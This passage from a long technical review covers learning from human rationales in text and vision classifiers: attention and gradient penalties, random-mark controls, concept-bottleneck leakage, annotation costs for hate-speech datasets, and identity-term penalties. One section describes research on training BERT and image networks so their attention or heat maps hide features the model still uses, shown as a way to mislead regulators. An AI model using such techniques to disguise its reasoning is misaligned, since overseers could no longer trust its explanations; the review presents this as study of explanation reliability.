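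| Rollout, forced | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 ± 0.8 | 89.6 ± 2.7 | 92.4 ± 0.8 |
| Input times gradient, forced | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 ± 1.5 | 75.8 ± 15.1 | 89.0 ± 6.2 |

The ordinary attention penalty greatly improved the agreement of top-layer attention but left the agreement of DecompX almost unchanged. The agreement of a third method, ALTI, which combines information from all layers, rose only from 59.0 to 64.5. Layer-by-layer measurements showed that the penalty had changed agreement only in the top layer.

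F1 on unseen reviews still rose slightly, from 91.0 to 93.1 on long film reviews and by less than a point on Yelp and two other collections. The averages rose mainly because fewer runs scored badly. Only the Yelp difference is large compared with the variation between runs, and it would not be significant after correcting for testing four datasets. Average F1 on long film reviews was also higher with the rollout penalty, although that penalty had hardly changed any attribution, including rollout itself. If that rise was real, greater reliance on the marked words did not cause it.

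The rollout penalty had so little effect because the model could not match the rationales without getting worse at the task, and the researchers chose settings by task loss. Disagreement stayed at about twice the lowest level they could reach by training on the rationales alone. They therefore replaced the weighted sum of the two losses with a constraint:

minimize L_task, subject to Φ ≤ b

where Φ is the disagreement with the rationales and b is close to its lowest achievable value. Forcing rollout to match in this way did change what the model relied on, and agreement rose throughout the network. But F1 fell by 3.3 points on SST and by 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four unseen collections. Forcing attention to match still did not move DecompX.

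The best defense of the penalty is that this constraint is extreme. A model that must ignore nearly everything outside the rationale also loses useful context, but a moderate shift toward the marked words might help. We would expect the larger drop on SST if the model had given up some clues that work only there, although general damage could also cause it. Ferreira and colleagues varied the penalty weight from 0 to 100, but they reported the trade-off only for SST. The best amount of extra reliance on the marked words remains an open question.

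The study covers one task and one pretrained model, and its training rationales come from a heuristic applied to SST's existing annotations. DecompX could not handle the long film reviews, so the researchers checked what the models relied on in unseen data mainly with 50 short Yelp reviews. A language model annotated these reviews, and the researchers corrected the annotations. Within these limits, agreement with rationales did not predict F1 on unseen reviews, whether agreement was measured on SST or on the unseen reviews.

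### How a model can satisfy a penalty without changing its reasons

Penalizing a transformer's top-layer attention does not prevent its lower layers from combining information from different words. The top layer can therefore attend to a marked word while the model still uses an unmarked one.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, produced such models on purpose. They added this penalty to the task loss:

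−λ log(1 − a)

where a is the total attention on a list of forbidden words. In one task, a model had to identify a person's gender from a biography, and a program had assigned the labels by looking at the pronouns. BERT's average attention on the pronouns fell from 80.8% to less than 0.001%, but its accuracy stayed at 99.9%. Without the pronouns it could reach only 72.8%, so it must still have been using them.

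The researchers found two ways a model can rely on pronouns even when it puts little attention on them. A recurrent network passes information from word to word before it computes attention. When the researchers set its attention on the pronouns to zero after training, it still classified over 99% of the biographies correctly. In the same test, the accuracy of a simpler model without this route fell to about 50%. Training had instead made its vectors for the pronouns much longer. Attention multiplies each vector by a weight, so a weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 50 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 1.

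Altered attention can also mislead people. Three graduate students looked at biographies that two models had sorted into physicians and surgeons, with words highlighted according to each model's attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the altered model's. Both models used gender and were about 96% accurate.

Pruthi and colleagues wanted to show how a dishonest developer could fool a regulator. But an honest developer who marks pronouns as irrelevant and penalizes attention on them would use nearly the same loss and could unknowingly end up with the same classifier.

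Gradient-based heat maps have a similar weakness. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained three image networks so that their heat maps highlighted the wrong parts of the picture, such as its frame. Accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. They then tested one altered network by disturbing parts of the images in the order of importance given by a heat map. Using the original network's heat map impaired both networks almost equally, while using the altered network's heat map did less damage than disturbing parts at random. The altered network was therefore still relying on roughly the same evidence as the original.

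Changes made to fool one heat map method often fooled others too, so a second method is not always an independent check. Methods that average gradients over many noisy copies of an image were harder to fool. Producing a convincing false heat map for one of them lowered accuracy by about ten percentage points, even counting a prediction as correct if the right answer was among the network's top five.

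Despite these results, some penalties change more than the explanation. In the experiments with planted shortcuts, the penalty restored accuracy when the shortcut became random, which could not have happened if only the heat maps had changed. The objection that penalties change only the explanation applies mainly to studies whose evidence is a better-looking explanation. It does not apply to methods that leave attributions out of the loss, such as training on rewritten examples or the text fragments of Resck and colleagues.

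### Training with irrelevant and random marks

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it. Models often answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others for a given type of question. The VQA-CPv2 benchmark uses different answer frequencies in training and testing, so models that do this score lower. Two methods, HINT and SCR, improved accuracy on it by 8 to 10 points by training the model so that its gradients favor image regions that human annotations identified as relevant.

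Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated this training with the wrong regions. The table shows mean test accuracy over five runs. Without any marks, the model scored 40.1%.

| Regions marked as relevant | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Regions from human annotations | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Regions people considered irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 |
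| Random regions | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Random regions, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The differences between the rows are not statistically significant. Models trained on human marks and models trained on random marks were also either both right or both wrong on about 90% of the questions. Human marks made the models somewhat more likely to use a relevant region, but even then only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

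Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the penalty worked as a regularizer, which kept the model from fitting its training data too closely. On VQA-CPv2, a model that fits the training answers less closely also relies less on their misleading frequencies. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to 73.9% with HINT and to 75.9% with SCR. On a related dataset where the answer frequencies stay the same, both methods reduced validation accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

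To test this account, the researchers added a second task to the model's normal training, which was to score every possible answer zero on 1% of the examples. This pointless task used no human marks, yet it raised test accuracy to 48.9%. If they had only compared training with human marks to training on labels alone, the marks would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement.

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) give the strongest reply in *VisFIS*. They agreed that earlier methods rarely beat models trained without marks. Their own method required more of the model, which had to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, be uncertain when given only the unmarked ones, be insensitive to unmarked regions, and have gradients that matched the marks. The table shows accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies.

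| Training method | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Labels, with random regions hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS with correct marks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random marks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

Here the content of the marks clearly mattered, but the gap between correct and random marks exaggerates the value of correct ones, because random marks made the models worse. Correct marks added 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.1 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT over the better of the two models without marks. The marks in CLEVR-XAI come from a program that has the exact location of every object. Only VQA-HAT, which shows the smallest gain, uses marks that people made directly, by unblurring the parts of an image they needed to answer the question.

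Across four million predictions, Ying and colleagues also found that when an explanation was faithful, the model was right about 90% of the time if the explanation matched the marks closely and about 12.5% of the time if it matched them poorly. When an explanation was unfaithful, how well it matched the marks had almost no relation to accuracy. VisFIS was more accurate than the model trained on labels alone, but its explanations matched the marks slightly less well on average. This fits the findings of Ferreira and colleagues, since agreement with the marks is weak evidence about a model's reasons unless the explanation is faithful.

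Inaccurate marks may also hide a real benefit of training on marked objects. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) points out that for many questions in these tests, the image features given to the model do not contain the evidence needed to answer correctly for the right reason. In GQA, matching by location marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, while matching by meaning found only 2.6. More than half of the marked objects were therefore irrelevant, so training on them was already partly training on random marks.

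Results from text are mixed as well. When Stacey and colleagues shuffled their attention targets, the small gain on unseen sentence pairs disappeared, so the choice of words mattered. But *Exploring Automatically Perturbed Natural Language Explanations in Relation Extraction* (2023) found that, for classifying how two things named in a sentence are related, randomly corrupted written explanations helped about as much as real ones. The paper attributes the benefit to the extra trainable text rather than its meaning.

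### Changing the marked features instead

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo and colleagues propose a perturbation loss that depends only on the model's predictions. A model therefore can't satisfy it by altering a heat map, as it can with a penalty on attributions.

On the plant images, searching for damaging changes to the background raised worst-group accuracy from 54.8% to 78.5%, compared with 68.2% for the gradient penalty. On skin lesions, it raised worst-group accuracy from 55.9% to 64.4%, compared with 60.2% for the gradient penalty. But accuracy on cancers fell from 79.6% to 71.7% with the background search and to 63.2% with the gradient penalty. Both methods made the network better at recognizing harmless lesions without patches, partly in exchange for missing more cancers.

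Perturbation works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues illustrate this with a linear model in which D irrelevant features each equal the label y during training, and one relevant feature equals y plus noise with variance 1/K. If training adds random noise to the irrelevant features, the relevant feature gets the weight

K / (K + D)

With K = 10, this weight is 0.5 for 10 irrelevant features and 0.1 for 90. The model can average many noisy shortcuts to recover an accurate signal, so they remain useful even when each is disturbed separately.

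In one version of the digit experiment, half of every image was a decoy that revealed the label. Worst-group accuracy was 46.2% with the gradient penalty alone, 51.4% with the search for damaging changes alone, and 95.8% with both. The gradient penalty had reduced the network's response to the digit as well as to the decoy. Searching for damaging changes to the decoy preserved the response to the digit but left the network too sensitive to the decoy. All of these tests used images, where changing a region is easier than changing words without altering the rest of a sentence.

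### Concept scores that carry extra information

Concept bottlenecks have a related problem called leakage, in which a concept score carries information that the concept itself does not. Suppose a model gives two posts threat scores of 0.93 and 0.85 because they threaten different groups. The part of the model that predicts the label can then use the difference in scores to base its prediction partly on the group. A moderator reading the scores would see only two confident detections of a threat.

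Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* how much information can leak through predicted concept probabilities. They used two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, and removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were then false for every image, so their true values could not help, and guessing would get 50% accuracy. A network that received the predicted concept probabilities got 69%.

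The researchers had trained the concept predictor first, without the odd and even labels, so its training did not reward encoding whether a digit was odd or even. That information leaked anyway because the predictor outputs graded probabilities. An image that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher score than one that doesn't, and an image's two scores together roughly describe it.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested two other remedies. One adds unlabeled units to the bottleneck to absorb information that the named concepts leave out. In an artificial task, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model was given labels for only two. The true values of those two allow a score of 0.875, where guessing gives 0.5, but the model scored 0.999 by encoding information about the third concept in its representations of the other two. Adding an unlabeled unit did not reliably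 absorb this information. The other remedy makes the concept representations uncorrelated, but each could still be used to predict the other concepts, because uncorrelated quantities can depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding each score to 0 or 1 brought accuracy back to about 50% on tasks where the concepts contained no information about the label. Mahinpei and colleagues warn that rounding is not a complete solution, since many rounded concepts can together describe an image in detail even if each is meaningless. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that representing each concept with a list of numbers, a popular way to improve accuracy, tends to increase leakage.

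Leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures it by testing how well learned concepts predict the label compared with their true values, starting with the concepts least related to the label. Another approach uses mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the label if

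I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C its true value and Y the label. These quantities are difficult to estimate. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, validated such a measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs using one random start each. A standard concept bottleneck had a label leakage of 0.052, and two designs with richer concept representations had 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

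*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is useful because lists of concepts are almost always incomplete. For example, a model with no concept for scales cannot identify reptiles accurately unless that information reaches the label some other way. The paper proposes training the model to predict well when all of its concepts have their true values, and reports that such models can use leaked information and still respond properly to corrections.

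This is a good defense of accuracy and corrections, but it does not show whether a bottleneck protects against shortcuts. Leaked information may represent a legitimate concept that developers forgot, such as dehumanizing comparisons, or a shortcut, such as the name of a group. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but treats shortcuts as a general problem of neural networks and does not try to answer the objection.

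### Controls for a convincing study

A study that credits human reasons with a gain needs controls that separate the content of those reasons from everything else that changed in training:

- Researchers should repeat the training with random or shuffled marks. They should also include a well-tuned regularizer that uses no marks, because random marks can do harm and make the real ones look better.
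- They should check the trained model with attribution methods that the penalty did not target, preferably ones that work in a different way.
- They should change the supposedly irrelevant features in test examples and record whether the predictions change. This tests the model's behavior directly.
- They should report accuracy on the training data and on new data from the same source, where a regularizer that merely weakens the model will show its cost.
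- For concept bottlenecks, they should compare graded with rounded scores, test concepts that are known to be irrelevant, and correct concepts to see whether the label responds.

Researchers also need to train each method many times from different random starts. *ER-TEST* used three runs per method, but with the variation that Ferreira and colleagues found on long film reviews, a study would need about 45 for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of 2.1 points.

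None of these checks can replace a test on data with different correlations. Ying and colleagues measured whether their models answered correctly from the marked regions, ignored other regions and were uncertain without evidence. They used these measurements to predict accuracy on questions with changed answer frequencies. Ordinary accuracy on the training source had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed questions, and adding these measurements lowered the correlation to 0.852.

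## How well annotators agree and what annotation costs

Annotators may agree that a post is hateful but highlight different words as the reason. The training target then depends on who highlighted the post and how the developers combined the highlights. Highlighting and rewriting text also take time that annotators could spend labeling new examples, so a method that improves a classifier can still be a poor use of the budget.

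### Who marked the main datasets

One person highlighted all 1,800 training reviews for Zaidan and colleagues, so a classifier trained on them learns that person's view of what counts as a reason. e-SNLI has 550,000 training pairs, but only one crowd worker highlighted each pair. In 2019, DeYoung and colleagues put both datasets and five others into a common format called ERASER. Many later studies use ERASER's measures to compare a model's highlights with people's.

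In *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected rationales for hate speech through Mechanical Turk. They searched the social networks Twitter and Gab for posts containing words from lists of abusive terms, and kept 20,148. Three workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. The majority label was hateful for 5,935 posts, offensive for 5,480 and normal for 7,814. On the remaining 919, all three chose different labels.

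Two or three workers then highlighted the words that justified the label on each hateful or offensive post, marking between five and six words on average. Mathew and colleagues could not always get the people who had labeled a post to highlight it, so some workers justified labels that others had chosen. The search method also favored posts with obvious vocabulary. The three most common content words in the hateful rationales, two slurs and "moslems", appear in 30% of all hateful posts, so a classifier can learn little from these rationales about hatred expressed in polite words.

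For HateBRXplain, two experts labeled 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians as offensive or not and marked rationales. For a 2021 SemEval competition, crowd workers marked the toxic passages in about 10,000 comments from news sites.

*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports two measures of agreement for the English and Portuguese hate speech datasets. Krippendorff's α is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Overlap is the number of words that both annotators marked divided by the number that at least one marked.

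| Dataset | α for labels | α for rationales | Overlap of rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.35 |
| HateBRXplain | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Mathew and colleagues report a slightly higher α of 0.46 for the HateXplain labels. The Portuguese annotators were experts choosing between two labels, while the English annotators were crowd workers choosing among three, so the difference may not be due to language.

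Low agreement also makes test results harder to interpret. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers looked at 597 disputed cases in the HateXplain test set and judged 335 of them problematic. Those 335 cases make up about a sixth of the test set.

Training annotators can raise agreement. *X-MuTeST* (2026), which presents a hate speech dataset in three languages, reports that the first round of rationales was too inconsistent, so the annotators attended more guidance sessions and marked the data again. Agreement rose to a substantial level in all three languages. But this meant paying for the work more than once, and annotators trained on the same guidelines may also omit the same things.

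### Merging rationales that disagree

Most training methods need one target per post, so developers have to merge the annotators' marks. Muscato and colleagues cite a post that attacks supporters of "illegal immigration and islamic culture refugees" as idiots, progressives and globalists. Two annotators labeled it hateful and one labeled it offensive.

A majority vote keeps the words that at least two of the three annotators marked, while a union keeps every word that anyone marked. Mathew and colleagues instead average the marks and convert the averages into attention weights that add up to one. If a is the share of annotators who marked a word, its weight is

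e^(a/τ) / Σ e^(a/τ)

where the sum runs over all the words in the post. The developer chooses τ, and a smaller value concentrates the weight on the words with the most marks. The table applies each method to the example, using two illustrative values of τ.

| Words | Annotators who marked them | Majority vote | Union | Weight, τ = 1 | Weight, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.105 | 0.221 |
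| illegal, liberal | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| The seven other words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.001 |

The majority vote discards "idiot", the only plain insult in the post, and keeps "islamic". A classifier trained to match this target would attend to the name of a religion and ignore the insult. Averaging preserves some of the disagreement, but with τ = 1 a word that everyone marked gets less than three times the weight of a word that nobody marked. With τ = 0.2, "idiot" again gets almost no weight.

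The merged rationale also mixes reasons for different labels. One annotator considered the post merely offensive and was outvoted on the label, but "liberal" stayed in the rationale only because that annotator had marked it too.

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their method for merging rationales as a majority vote, but it keeps any word marked by at least half of the annotators who supplied rationales. When only two people marked a post, one mark is enough, so the result is the union of their rationales. This may be an advantage, since Carton and colleagues found that missing a relevant word did more harm than including an irrelevant one. Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers on several kinds of merged rationale and found that no kind consistently produced the most accurate classifier, although they ran each setup only once.

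Normal posts need a separate rule because annotators marked no words in them. Mathew and colleagues give every word in these posts the same target weight, which trains the model to spread its attention evenly. Eilertsen and colleagues apply no attention penalty to these posts. Neither rule marks identity terms as irrelevant.

### Two editors of the same review

Annotators differ even more when they rewrite text. The two editors of each film review overlapped in only about 25% of the positions they changed. Kaushik and colleagues found even less overlap for replacements alone (19.3%) and insertions alone (14.3%), which suggests that one editor often replaced a word where the other inserted something.

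In reviews of up to 50 words, though, the editors' overlap was 41.6%, slightly above the 35% for rationales in HateXplain, where posts average 23 words. The tasks and texts differ, but editors seem no less consistent than people who highlight words.

Disagreement between annotators is a bigger problem for highlighting than for editing. Two editors may revise a text differently to reverse its label, but both revisions are correct training examples, and the variety may help the classifier. When two annotators highlight different words, a penalty that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant will discourage the model from using evidence that one of them considered important.

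### Timing labels and rationales

For *ER-TEST*, Joshi and colleagues timed crowd workers on 200 short film review extracts from SST, with three workers per extract. One group chose a label, a second received the correct label and highlighted the words that supported it, and a third chose a label and highlighted the supporting words.

| Task | Seconds per extract | Pay per extract | Hourly pay if the time is for one worker | Hourly pay if the time covers all three |
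|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 140.6 | $0.25 | $6.40 | $19.21 |
| Rationale | 110.3 | $0.30 | $9.79 | $29.37 |
| Both | 263.1 | $0.35 | $4.79 | $14.37 |

The paper does not specify whether these times are per worker, but each is probably the total for three people. That fits much better with the paper's statement that every worker earned at least $16 an hour, and more than two minutes would be a long time for one person to decide whether a sentence is favorable. One worker therefore probably needed about 37 seconds to mark a rationale and 47 to choose a label.

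The ratios between the tasks are the same under either interpretation. Doing both tasks together took slightly longer than the combined time for doing them separately, so workers apparently saved no time by reading the extract only once. Zaidan and colleagues similarly found that choosing a label and highlighting the reasons for it took about twice as long as labeling alone.

Joshi and colleagues then asked how best to spend additional annotation time on a training set of 1,000 labeled extracts. From the measured times, they calculated that annotators could produce 16 rationales in half an hour or 615 new labels in 24 hours. On unseen review datasets, they found that half an hour of rationale work helped about as much as 24 hours of labeling.

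That would make rationales almost fifty times as efficient, but the evidence is weak. Each result is an average of three runs, and adding a small number of new labels often appeared to make the classifier worse. The table shows the same problem on a contrast set of edited film reviews, where the score is the percentage of sets that the classifier got entirely right.

| Annotation time | New labels | Rationales only | New labels with rationales |
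|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 | 71.8 ± 6.8 |
| 30 minutes | 68.7 ± 9.2 | 72.2 ± 4.4 | 65.2 ± 16.9 |
| 5 hours | 71.6 ± 3.0 | 72.4 ± 4.6 | 74.5 ± 5.0 |
| 24 hours | 71.6 ± 8.8 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 70.7 ± 11.9 |
| 48 hours | 77.1 ± 1.5 | 73.4 ± 5.4 | 78.7 ± 1.1 |

Thirteen new labels are unlikely to have lowered a classifier's score by three points, and seven new examples with rationales are unlikely to have lowered it by more than six. Up to 24 hours, the differences between the columns are mostly smaller than the variation between runs. At 48 hours, both kinds of new example do better than rationales alone.

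The last comparison has a flaw, however. The results for 24 and 48 hours of rationale work are identical in every digit, including on the validation data. Joshi and colleagues took these rationales only from the original 1,000 extracts, but 48 hours would have been enough to mark 1,556. The experiment therefore can't show what a second 24 hours of marking would have achieved. It does illustrate that a team that only adds rationales eventually runs out of labeled examples to mark.

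On functional tests, classifiers trained on labels alone did best with 30 minutes of annotation, and those trained on rationales alone did best with 10 or 30 minutes. More annotation is unlikely to make a classifier worse at such basic abilities, so these results also suggest that noise was large compared with the effects.

### The price of a rewrite

Workers for Kaushik and colleagues spent about five minutes revising a film review and four minutes revising a sentence for natural language inference. They received $0.65 per revision, or about $7.80 an hour for film reviews. Three people checked each revised sentence pair, at $0.15 per check. Payments for the whole study came to $10,778, not counting the researchers' own time, which included four weeks reading every revised film review.

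Shorter edits cost less. Khashabi and colleagues, for example, paid $0.20 for each edit to a question. Huang and colleagues report that most of the contrast sets in Gardner and colleagues (2020) took one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. Those editors were language-processing researchers, whose time costs more than a crowd worker's. But a contrast set is for testing, so a team needs only a few hundred or a thousand examples. A team that can't afford to rewrite its training data may still be able to afford a good test for shortcuts.

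### A budget for 20,148 posts

These rates give a rough cost for adding human reasons to a dataset the size of HateXplain. The table uses the *ER-TEST* times as printed and assumes a wage of $16 an hour for all annotators.

| Work | Hours | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| One rationale for every post | 617 | $9,878 |
| One rationale for each of the 11,415 hateful or offensive posts | 350 | $5,596 |
| One rewrite of every post, at five minutes each | 1,679 | $26,864 |
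| One rewrite of every post, at four minutes each | 1,343 | $21,491 |
| Labels for 20,148 new posts | 787 | $12,587 |

At the piece rates Kaushik and colleagues paid, one rewrite per post would cost $16,118 with one check and $22,163 with three. If the times in *ER-TEST* cover three workers, a single rationale for every post would take only about 206 hours, and a single label for every new post would take about 262 hours.

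The rationale estimate should transfer fairly well to social media posts, because SST extracts are also short. Film reviews are much longer than posts, so five minutes may be too high an estimate for rewriting a post. But people spent four minutes on a single sentence, so deciding what to change probably takes most of the time, and short posts probably wouldn't be much faster to rewrite.

A worker could label about two new posts in the five minutes one rewrite takes, or about six if the *ER-TEST* times are totals for three people. This is a serious problem for collecting training data by rewriting, because Huang and colleagues found that a revised sentence pair was no more useful than a new one. Rewriting is easier to justify when new examples are scarce or when every available example contains the same shortcut.

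### Reading and writing abuse

Wages do not measure the burden of reading harmful text. HateXplain required 60,444 labels, or about 240 posts for each of the 253 workers who passed the pilot, if they shared the work equally. More than half of the posts were hateful or offensive. Collecting at least two rationales for each of those meant another 22,830 readings or more, and highlighting the reasons requires close attention to the abuse. Mathew and colleagues warned workers about the content before they started, which let people decline the work, but somebody still had to read the posts.

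Rewriting a hateful post to make it harmless means removing abuse, but reversing the labels of the 7,814 normal posts would mean paying people to write abuse. A team could revise only the harmful posts, but then every revision would be harmless, and a classifier could learn to treat traces of editing as a sign of harmlessness. This risk is realistic because BERT could usually distinguish revised film reviews from originals.

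Policies also change after annotators have finished. HateXplain's list of target groups has no category for disabled people, although "retarded" is among the three most common content words in its rationales for posts labeled offensive. If a platform decided to treat attacks on disabled people as hate speech, it would have to review many of those posts. The highlighted words might remain useful, but rewritten examples would need relabeling wherever the new policy changed the correct label for the original or the rewrite.

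Concept labels should be easier to reuse when a policy changes. If annotators have recorded separately whether a post contains a threat and whether it quotes someone else, developers can adopt a new rule about quoted threats by retraining only the step that predicts the label from the concepts. They need new annotation only when the policy depends on a concept that annotators didn't record.

Most of the annotation expense recurs with each new language, because slurs and their reclaimed uses differ and annotators need to know the culture as well as the vocabulary. At the *ER-TEST* rate, annotating one rationale per post for 20,148 posts in each of ten languages would take about 6,170 hours. Existing resources are much smaller, and Muscato and colleagues limited their study to English and Portuguese partly because few suitable datasets exist.

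### Letting a model do the first draft

A trained model can mark words for almost nothing, so the cost depends mainly on how carefully people have to check its marks. Eilertsen and colleagues trained BERT to match the human rationales in HateXplain. About 94% of the words it highlighted were also in the human rationales, but it found only 58% of the words people had marked. A reviewer would therefore need to add words more often than remove them, and one who only approved or rejected highlighted words would miss most of the errors. Training the model also required thousands of human rationales, so it could lower the cost of extending a dataset but not of starting one. General language models avoid that initial expense, although Ferreira and colleagues still corrected the marks one made on their Yelp reviews.

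People can label a machine's rewrite much faster than they can write their own. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool in which GPT-4o alters a sentence and a person labels the result. The 18 participants labeled an average of 84.6 items each in 25 minutes, or about 18 seconds per item, when the tool showed the changed words in black and the rest in gray. Without this highlighting, they labeled about 70.

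At that speed, checking one machine-written rewrite for each of 20,148 posts would take about 99 hours. Many rewrites would fail, since ChatGPT left the label unchanged in 42% of the hate speech revisions that Sen and colleagues examined. If replacements failed at the same rate, checking until every post had a successful rewrite would take about 171 hours in total, roughly a tenth of the time needed to write the revisions by hand. But the participants labeled emotions in tales or topics in Yelp reviews, using their own definitions of the labels. Checking hate speech against a fixed policy would probably be slower, and the study did not measure how many bad rewrites people would accept at that pace.

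## Studies of hate speech and toxicity classifiers

To show that a training method has improved a harm classifier, researchers have to report its false negative rate (the share of harmful texts it misses) as well as its false positive rate, because a classifier that never flags anything has a false positive rate of zero. They also need test data in which identity terms do not predict the label as they did in training, because otherwise a classifier that relies on those terms will still do well. Many studies meet only some of these conditions.

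### Penalties on identity terms

At Google, Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, the source that Dixon and colleagues had used. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%. They then added a penalty on identity terms, using an attribution method called integrated gradients. It follows a straight line from a neutral input x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients along the way:

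aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt

Here f is the predicted probability of toxicity, and the penalty is λ Σ aᵢ², summed over the identity terms only. In the earlier two-feature classifier with weights (2, 2), the identity term in a toxic post gets an attribution of 0.34. The gradient of the probability at the post itself is only 0.09, because the classifier is already confident there. Each attribution requires computing many gradients, so training took 30 minutes instead of one minute.

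With the penalty, the two sentences got probabilities of 14.1% and 14.4%. On held-out comments that contained identity terms, false positives fell from 1.1% to 0.8% of all comments, and missed toxic comments rose from 5.7% to 5.8%. Together with the F1 scores, these shares imply a false positive rate of about 1.3% without the penalty and 0.9% with it, and a false negative rate of about 43% either way. Replacing every identity term with the same placeholder reduced false positives just as much, but the classifier then missed about 62% of the toxic comments.

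Those comments came from the same source as the training data. The only test in which identity terms were not correlated with toxicity used template sentences such as "Being [identity] is wonderful" and "You are a moronic [identity]". Liu and Avci summed the absolute differences between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate. This sum fell from 2.77 to 0.01, and the equivalent sum for false negatives fell from 3.51 to 0.11. These results show that the penalty removed the shortcut, but only in very simple sentences. Liu and Avci acknowledge that the classifier also ignores an identity term when somebody uses it as an insult.

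They also tried the opposite, training the network to give listed toxic words a high attribution. This helped a lot when they used only 1% or 5% of the training data, but little when they used more. With very little data, however, a rule that flagged any comment containing a listed word did better than either network.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tested a similar penalty on BERT, which they trained on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. They took 25 identity terms from the features that a linear classifier relied on most. To measure false positives, they collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing these terms and assumed that none were hateful.

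The attribution method hides a word and measures how much the hate score falls, averaged over many versions of the post in which a language model has rewritten the neighboring words. The penalty is α times the sum of the squared average drops for the identity terms. Because of the averaging, the classifier can still use a term in combination with its context. Suppose a term raises the score by 2 only when it is next to an insult, and 5% of the rewritten contexts contain one. Its average effect is 0.1, so its penalty before multiplying by α is 0.01, compared with 4 for a term that raises the score by 2 in every context.

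| Training method | Precision on Gab | Recall on Gab | F1 on Gab | False positive rate on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 69.9 | 66.8 | 67.9 | 22.2 |
| Identity terms deleted | 67.6 | 60.1 | 63.4 | 10.2 |
| Penalty, α = 0.1 | 70.2 | 69.0 | 69.5 | 16.8 |
| Penalty, α = 1 | 64.3 | 69.4 | 66.7 | 9.9 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags. The results are averages of ten runs. The stronger penalty and deleting the identity terms each cut false positives on news by more than half, but the penalty did so without making the classifier miss more hate on Gab. This is the best evidence that penalizing identity terms is better than deleting them.

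With the stronger penalty, the classifier wrongly flagged about 143 of the 1,214 harmless posts in the Gab test set, up from about 107. These counts are estimated from the average precision and recall and the test set's 372 hateful posts. The weaker penalty avoided this increase but achieved less than half of the stronger penalty's improvement on news articles. Those articles contain no hate, so they can't be used to test whether the penalty made the classifier miss more hate outside Gab.

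The improvement was smaller when Kennedy and colleagues trained on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The stronger penalty reduced the false positive rate on news from 7.7% to 4.6%, and recall stayed at about 54%. Ordinary BERT already had a much lower false positive rate when trained on this data, so there was less to correct.

### A penalty that made the gaps wider

In an appendix to *ER-TEST*, Joshi and colleagues also trained a classifier on Stormfront and tested it on tweets and Gab posts. They combined input times gradient with five agreement criteria, including Huber loss, which mixes squared and absolute error. The table gives the sum of the differences between each identity term's false positive rate and the overall rate, so lower is better.

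| Training method | Stormfront (training source) | Tweets | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
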